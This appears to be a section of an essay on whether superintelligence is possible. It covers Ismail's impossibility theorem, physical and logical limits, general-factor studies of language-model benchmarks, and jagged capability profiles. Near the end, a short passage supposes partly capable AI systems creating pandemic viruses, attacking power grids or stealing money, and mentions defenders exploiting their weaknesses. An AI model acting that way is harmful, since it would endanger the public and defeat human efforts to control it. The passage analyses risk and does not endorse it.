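An economist has gone further and offered a proof that people could always beat a machine at something. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, defines a superhuman AI as one that outperforms a representative person in at least one two-player game, is never outperformed in any, and never plays worse than an average person in the judgement of experts. His theorem says that no such AI can exist if three assumptions hold:

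1. *Freedom of the Mind*: the AI cannot copy the person's brain or otherwise predict the person's choices.
2. *Access*: the person can read the AI's source code and so knows its strategy.
3. *Rationality*: the person chooses the best reply to that strategy.

The proof uses the centipede game. In a ten-turn version, two players alternate, and each can stop the game or pass. Whoever stops on turn *t* gets *t* + 1 dollars and the other player gets *t* − 1. If nobody stops, the player who passed last gets $10 and the other gets $12. On turn ten, stopping pays $11 and passing pays $10, so a rational player stops. The player on turn nine can foresee this and stops too, preferring $10 now to $9 later. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. If each player expects the other to reason this way, the first player stops on turn one and gets $2, and the other gets nothing.

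In experiments, most people pass for several turns and earn much more than they would by stopping at once. An AI that usually stopped at once would play worse than an average person, so a superhuman AI has to pass reasonably often. But a person who has read its code can work out when it will stop. If it plans to stop on turn eight, the person stops on turn seven and gets $8 while the AI gets $6. The person has then outperformed the AI, which contradicts the definition of a superhuman AI.

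Ismail acknowledges that the theorem fails if any of its assumptions is false. Without access to the AI's code, the person has to guess its strategy and may guess wrong. An irrational person may choose badly even after reading the code. An AI that could predict the person's choices might be the one to stop first. He recommends that governments strictly regulate the digital copying of brains and make AI research widely accessible.

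The chaos that AI Impacts finds in the brain lends some support to the first assumption. Access to the AI's parameters is much less realistic, because companies guard those of their best models, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers. The person would have to run a copy of the AI for every situation that might arise, with as much computing power as the AI itself. The definition is also stricter than the weak reading, because a single lost game disqualifies the machine, even if it earns $6 instead of $2. The theorem therefore does little to undermine the idea of superintelligence, but it does identify a real weakness of digital minds, which is that anyone who obtains a copy can rehearse against it as often as they like.

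### Six limits and what they leave open

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence. The right-hand column gives an illustration of each.

| Limit | What it covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the energy needed for computation, and the most information that a space can hold | A signal along the Earth's surface takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach the opposite side |
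| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace | A 52-week drug trial takes 52 weeks |
| Physical manipulation | The time, energy and materials needed to rearrange matter, and arrangements that are impossible | Someone has to pour the concrete for even a perfectly designed dam |
| Observation and control | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision | A forecast of the pinball fails after a dozen or so bounces |
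| Complexity | Problems that take too many steps to solve | Perfect chess on ever larger boards |
| Logic | Questions that no procedure can settle | Whether an arbitrary program will ever stop |

These limits mean that none of the abilities can be unlimited, but they are much less useful for judging a particular feat. Genewein and colleagues caution that one cannot easily tell from the list whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a complete human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

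Some of the limits are too remote to matter soon. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer running on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, could therefore erase up to about seven billion trillion bits a second, far more than any existing machine could on that power.

In other cases, the answer depends on the exact feat. If chaos matters to a brain as AI Impacts suspects, a simulation of a particular person would soon diverge from the original and could not predict what that person will say next week, though it might still think as well as they do. Restoring the climate would not require forecasting the weather on a given day, but it would require enormous amounts of energy and equipment to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

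The list gives almost no guidance on ageing. Bowhead whales can live more than 200 years, so nothing in physics prevents a large mammal from living much longer than people do. Whether a treatment could give a human body the same lifespan depends on biology that nobody yet understands.

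## Do these abilities arrive together?

Different limits apply to recall, languages, information access and inference, so a system could be close to the limit of one and a long way from another. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to have all four abilities is therefore assuming that they arrive together. Suppose each has an 80% chance of reaching some high standard by a certain date. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them reach it is

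0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

If four abilities each have an 80% chance of arriving and share a single cause, so that either all of them arrive or none does, the chance of getting all four is 0.8. If no two of them can be missing together, the chance falls to 0.2, because each ability is then missing in a different fifth of the possible futures. Partial dependence gives a chance in between. For example, if the first ability has an 80% chance, and each of the others has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have arrived, the chance of getting all four is 0.8 × 0.95³, or about 0.69.

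These percentages are invented, but researchers have measured how closely the abilities of real AI systems go together.

### Scores that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He suggested that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, explains this. Several researchers have looked for a similar factor in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They calculate how much of the variance, the differences between the models' scores, one factor can account for. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the method called principal component analysis gives

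share of variance = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

Five unrelated tests therefore give 20% rather than zero, and five tests with a correlation of 0.875 give 90%.

The 90% figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and is based on 19 models' results on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a weaker but still dominant factor in a much larger sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models.

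| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Typical studies of people | – | – | 40–50% |

The comparison with people is a little unfair. Ilić and Gignac suspect that their figure is too high because the benchmarks resemble one another more than the tests psychologists give to people. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which would make scores rise together even if nothing else connected them. When Krakauer removed this trend, the share fell from 90% to 77%, so it explains only a small part of the result.

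Krakauer also looked at what remained after he removed the general factor. Models that did unusually well in competition mathematics also tended to do so in graduate science, and the same was true of school arithmetic and programming. But arithmetic and graduate science had a correlation of −0.80. Some negative correlations are inevitable, because removing a shared average from five scores forces the remainders to balance. Their correlations have to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The way the tests pair up is more informative, and suggests that reasoning through hard problems and carrying out routine steps are partly separate skills.

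He thinks the general factor is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released in the year to March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. He accepts that four models are too few to confirm the change. The single strong factor found among 156 models in 2026 is better evidence, and it suggests that the general factor is not breaking up.

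Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability, which would be of little use if abilities did not mostly rise together. The highest score on the index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

But a general factor is weaker evidence than it seems that these abilities arrive together. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on algebra, and 10, 11 and 12 on counting objects in pictures. The scores are perfectly correlated, but all three models count poorly. The factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can miss a weakness they all share. The benchmarks in these studies also mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so they can't show whether a model remembers last week's work, speaks Kalamang or has permission to read a company's files.

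### Why one system can gain many skills

The simplest explanation for the correlations is that developers improve many skills by the same means. To predict the next word of a Spanish article about rents, a network needs Spanish, some economics and perhaps some arithmetic, and training adjusts the same set of parameters for all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which various abilities rose with the computing power used in training. Such training is close to a single shared cause for factual recall, inference and command of well-documented languages.

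Developers can also add a missing ability by giving a model an external tool. A model that can write a query for a search engine can use a database, a translation program or a proof checker in much the same way, because each takes text and returns text. A model that learns to use tools therefore gains many abilities at once.

A small addition to a system's memory can greatly improve its score on a test of inference. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same both times, so most of its apparent weakness in inference was a lack of memory.

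Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such additions, which they call "capability contortions". They argue that developers use long context windows to make up for a model's inability to learn from experience, and search engines to make up for its unreliable recall. In their view, this creates an illusion of general ability, and the systems still fail at tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. But people also use notebooks and libraries, and the usual definitions of superintelligence concern only results. A workaround counts against a system only where it fails, as search does when a model has high confidence in a wrong date and so doesn't look it up.

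Information access differs from the other three abilities because training can't give a system permission to open a hospital's files. If a single cause had an 80% chance of producing the other three together, and access had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all four arriving would be 64%. Better inference could make access more likely, since a capable system might earn the money to buy it. But it could also make access less likely, because people guard their records more carefully when they fear who might read them.

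### Intelligence with many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be measured on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator outperforms people at arithmetic. He also expects trade-offs, since engineers can't optimise a design in every respect at once.

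He is right that we can't rank a squirrel against a person with one number. But a system could still be ahead on every dimension, just as one box can be longer, wider and taller than another. Trade-offs are most severe when a design has fixed resources, as a brain does. The owner of a data centre can add computers, or run a separate program for each kind of task.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the dimensions separately. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on mental tests. Each ability is worth ten points and is divided into narrower ones with sample tasks. For long-term storage, for example, a model must recall the gist of a story it was given earlier, or keep following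 a user's preferences without a reminder. Anyone can give a model the tasks and judge its answers.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
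| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points in about two years, none of them for long-term memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Storage and retrieval are both part of what writers on superintelligence call near-perfect recall, so an ability that many people assume a computer must have was among the slowest to improve. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They recommend publishing the scores for each ability, because a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that an uneven system fails Hendrycks and colleagues' definition however well it does elsewhere, because it has to match people across all the abilities.

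The profile also leaves out some of the unevenness, because scores stop at ten points, the level of a highly proficient adult. A model with full marks in mathematics could be as capable as a good student, or it could solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century. The sample tasks are in English, and none tests access to information.

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website in August 2026. A newer model would probably score some points for storage, because models can now keep notes between sessions. A strict marker might dismiss the notes as another contortion, though.

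### Failures on easy questions

A model can have gaps much narrower than a whole ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, which differ only in details such as names or layout. The researchers put each question to each model six times, without tools. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

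The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% on this stricter measure. Some drop is unavoidable when 16 answers in a row have to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were random, it would get all 16 right for 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so for 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small share of families.

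The model's errors are concentrated in particular questions. Its chance of getting the same question right four times in a row averaged 97.5%, almost as high as for a single try, so when it fails a question, it usually fails it every time. Yet it generally gets the other three questions in the family right, whereas someone who couldn't count would fail all four. Different models often fail the same question, too. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong, though they rarely had trouble with the other three.

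Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudged positions or miscounted objects. An AI model classified the errors, and classification by a second model gave 72%. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strict measure fell by 42 points in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but by three in vision. Developers who improve inference through more reasoning can't expect vision to improve much with it.

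The exam makes models look more uneven than they are in ordinary use, because its designers kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. People are uneven too. On a larger set of draft questions, they did best with pictures (84%) and worst with mathematics and symbols (76%), the reverse of the models. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent people are, but a single person was right 90.8% of the time on one question from each family. At that rate, a person would get four such questions in a row right 68% of the time if the errors were independent.

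Scores on harder tests are also uneven. AGI Society lists results that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. The command-line tasks may also be harder for people, so the gap doesn't necessarily count against a strong general factor, which might be expected to produce more similar scores. Without human scores on both tests, nobody can tell which result is further from the human level.

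AGI Society adds that a company's achievements can make one of its systems look more complete than it is. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An unreleased model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra only formalised and verified it.

### Can a good memory get in the way?

If some of the abilities work against each other, the chance of getting all four could fall below 0.41. The best-known example of such a conflict is S., a Moscow newspaper reporter whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for almost thirty years. Luria's *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968) describes how S. could still repeat long lists of words or numbers more than fifteen years after learning them. But every word gave him a vivid mental picture, and the pictures distracted him from the meaning of what he read. He struggled with metaphors and abstract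 ideas. He once memorised a table of numbers whose rows began 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5 and 3 4 5 6 without noticing the pattern.

S. was only one man, and his memory may not have caused his difficulties. He also had strong synaesthesia, so sounds produced colours and tastes, and the flood of images could have caused the difficulties by itself. A machine can also keep its records separate from the network that looks for patterns, which S. could not do.

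Yuan and Chua (2026) similarly argue in *Situation Perception* that an AI system has to compress its experience into a small set of reusable concepts, because a system that keeps every detail will only memorise particular sequences of events. They offer no experiments, but the study of memorisation by Morris and colleagues gives their argument some support. The networks in that study memorised their training text until they ran out of capacity and only then began to generalise, so spare memory can delay generalisation.

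Leading models have to find patterns to predict their training text, because it is far too large to memorise. Giving such a model a perfect external store afterwards does not undo what it has learned.

Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication forces people to think in abstractions can be put in numbers. Genewein and colleagues explain the ratio that Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, uses to compare people with machines:

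embodiment factor = rate of internal processing / rate of input and output.

Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, according to a 2019 study of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. A computer with a fast connection can send a billion bits a second. If a person and a computer did the same amount of processing each second, the person would do about 25 million times as much for every bit sent.

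But models trained on human writing already seem able to reason with human abstractions. Slow speech can force a mind to compress, and a network's limited number of parameters has a similar effect. Lawrence could still be right that machines will form different abstractions from ours. That would make them harder to understand, but not necessarily worse at reasoning.

The "abstraction barrier" is a more serious worry. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that models trained mainly on human writing may be unable to go beyond human concepts. People had to extract ideas such as force and causality from the physical world, while a model gets them ready-made. If it can only recombine them, it may surpass people only in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward. They think it highly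 improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

No person of Newton's time could have done that either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and experiments to get from Newton to Einstein, so it would be fairer to ask whether the model could take the next step. Games offer some evidence that machines can form concepts of their own. The program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from it that went beyond existing human knowledge. They taught these concepts to four grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions that used them.

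But AlphaZero could test an idea in millions of games with fixed rules. A new concept in physics or biology has to hold up in experiments, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that this could limit progress to the pace of empirical science. Accurate predictions also don't prove that a model has found a good concept. Krakauer compares language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' movements by adding more and more circles, without finding the simpler law behind those movements.

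Even if the barrier is real, it may not prevent superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that large groups of fast copies could achieve far more than people, although no single copy would be much more original than a person. They also suggest systems that learn by acting in the world might overcome the barrier directly. The conflict between memory and abstraction is therefore a possible obstacle to the strong reading of inference, but only a weak reason to doubt that a machine could surpass humans at both.

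### What unevenness implies

Researchers call an uneven capability profile *jagged*, and disagree about how long the jaggedness will last and how much it matters.

Some gaps have closed quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in the spring of 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reported, while human testers solved every game on their first try. About half a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The early scores exaggerated the gap because the test squares the ratio of human steps to the system's steps, so a system that takes 100 steps where a person takes ten scores 1%. On the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's best score rose from 50% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% with Claude Fable 5.2.

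But when developers close one gap, researchers look for another. As long as models have any weakness, somebody can build a benchmark on which they do badly. Krakauer expects harder tests to keep revealing new dimensions of ability. Some gaps may also last because training improves skills that a program can check automatically, such as mathematics, more easily than skills that take months to judge.

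If jaggedness lasts, AI will not pass through a stage at which it is simply as capable as a person. Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks to already be superhuman at many of them. A system's weakest abilities determine when it reaches that level, and by then its strongest will have exceeded it for some time.

A jagged system could also be dangerous without having all of these abilities. If four abilities each have an 80% chance of arriving, the chance of getting at least one is 99.8% if they are independent (1 − 0.2⁴) and 80% if they share a single cause. Independence therefore makes a partly superhuman system more likely, even though it makes a complete superintelligence less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI as they define it, including systems that could create a pandemic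 virus, attack power grids or carry out AI research without human help. Most arguments about takeoff and catastrophe also depend on only some of the abilities.

The protection these weaknesses offer depends on who chooses the task. A household robot has to deal with whatever it finds in the kitchen, so poor vision would be a serious handicap. A system trying to steal money could stick to text and code, or pay someone to look at pictures. People defending against it could try to exploit its weaknesses. In about 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, for instance, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail or a false premise. But such a defence could stop working when the next model came out.

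AI could have some of these abilities long before it has all of them. Suppose that each of the four arrives at a random moment in the next ten years, independently of the others. On average, the first would arrive after two years and the last after eight. For about six years, AI would be superhuman in at least one respect but would not meet any definition that requires all four. If the abilities shared a single cause and arrived together, people would have no partly superhuman systems to learn from before they faced one with all four abilities.
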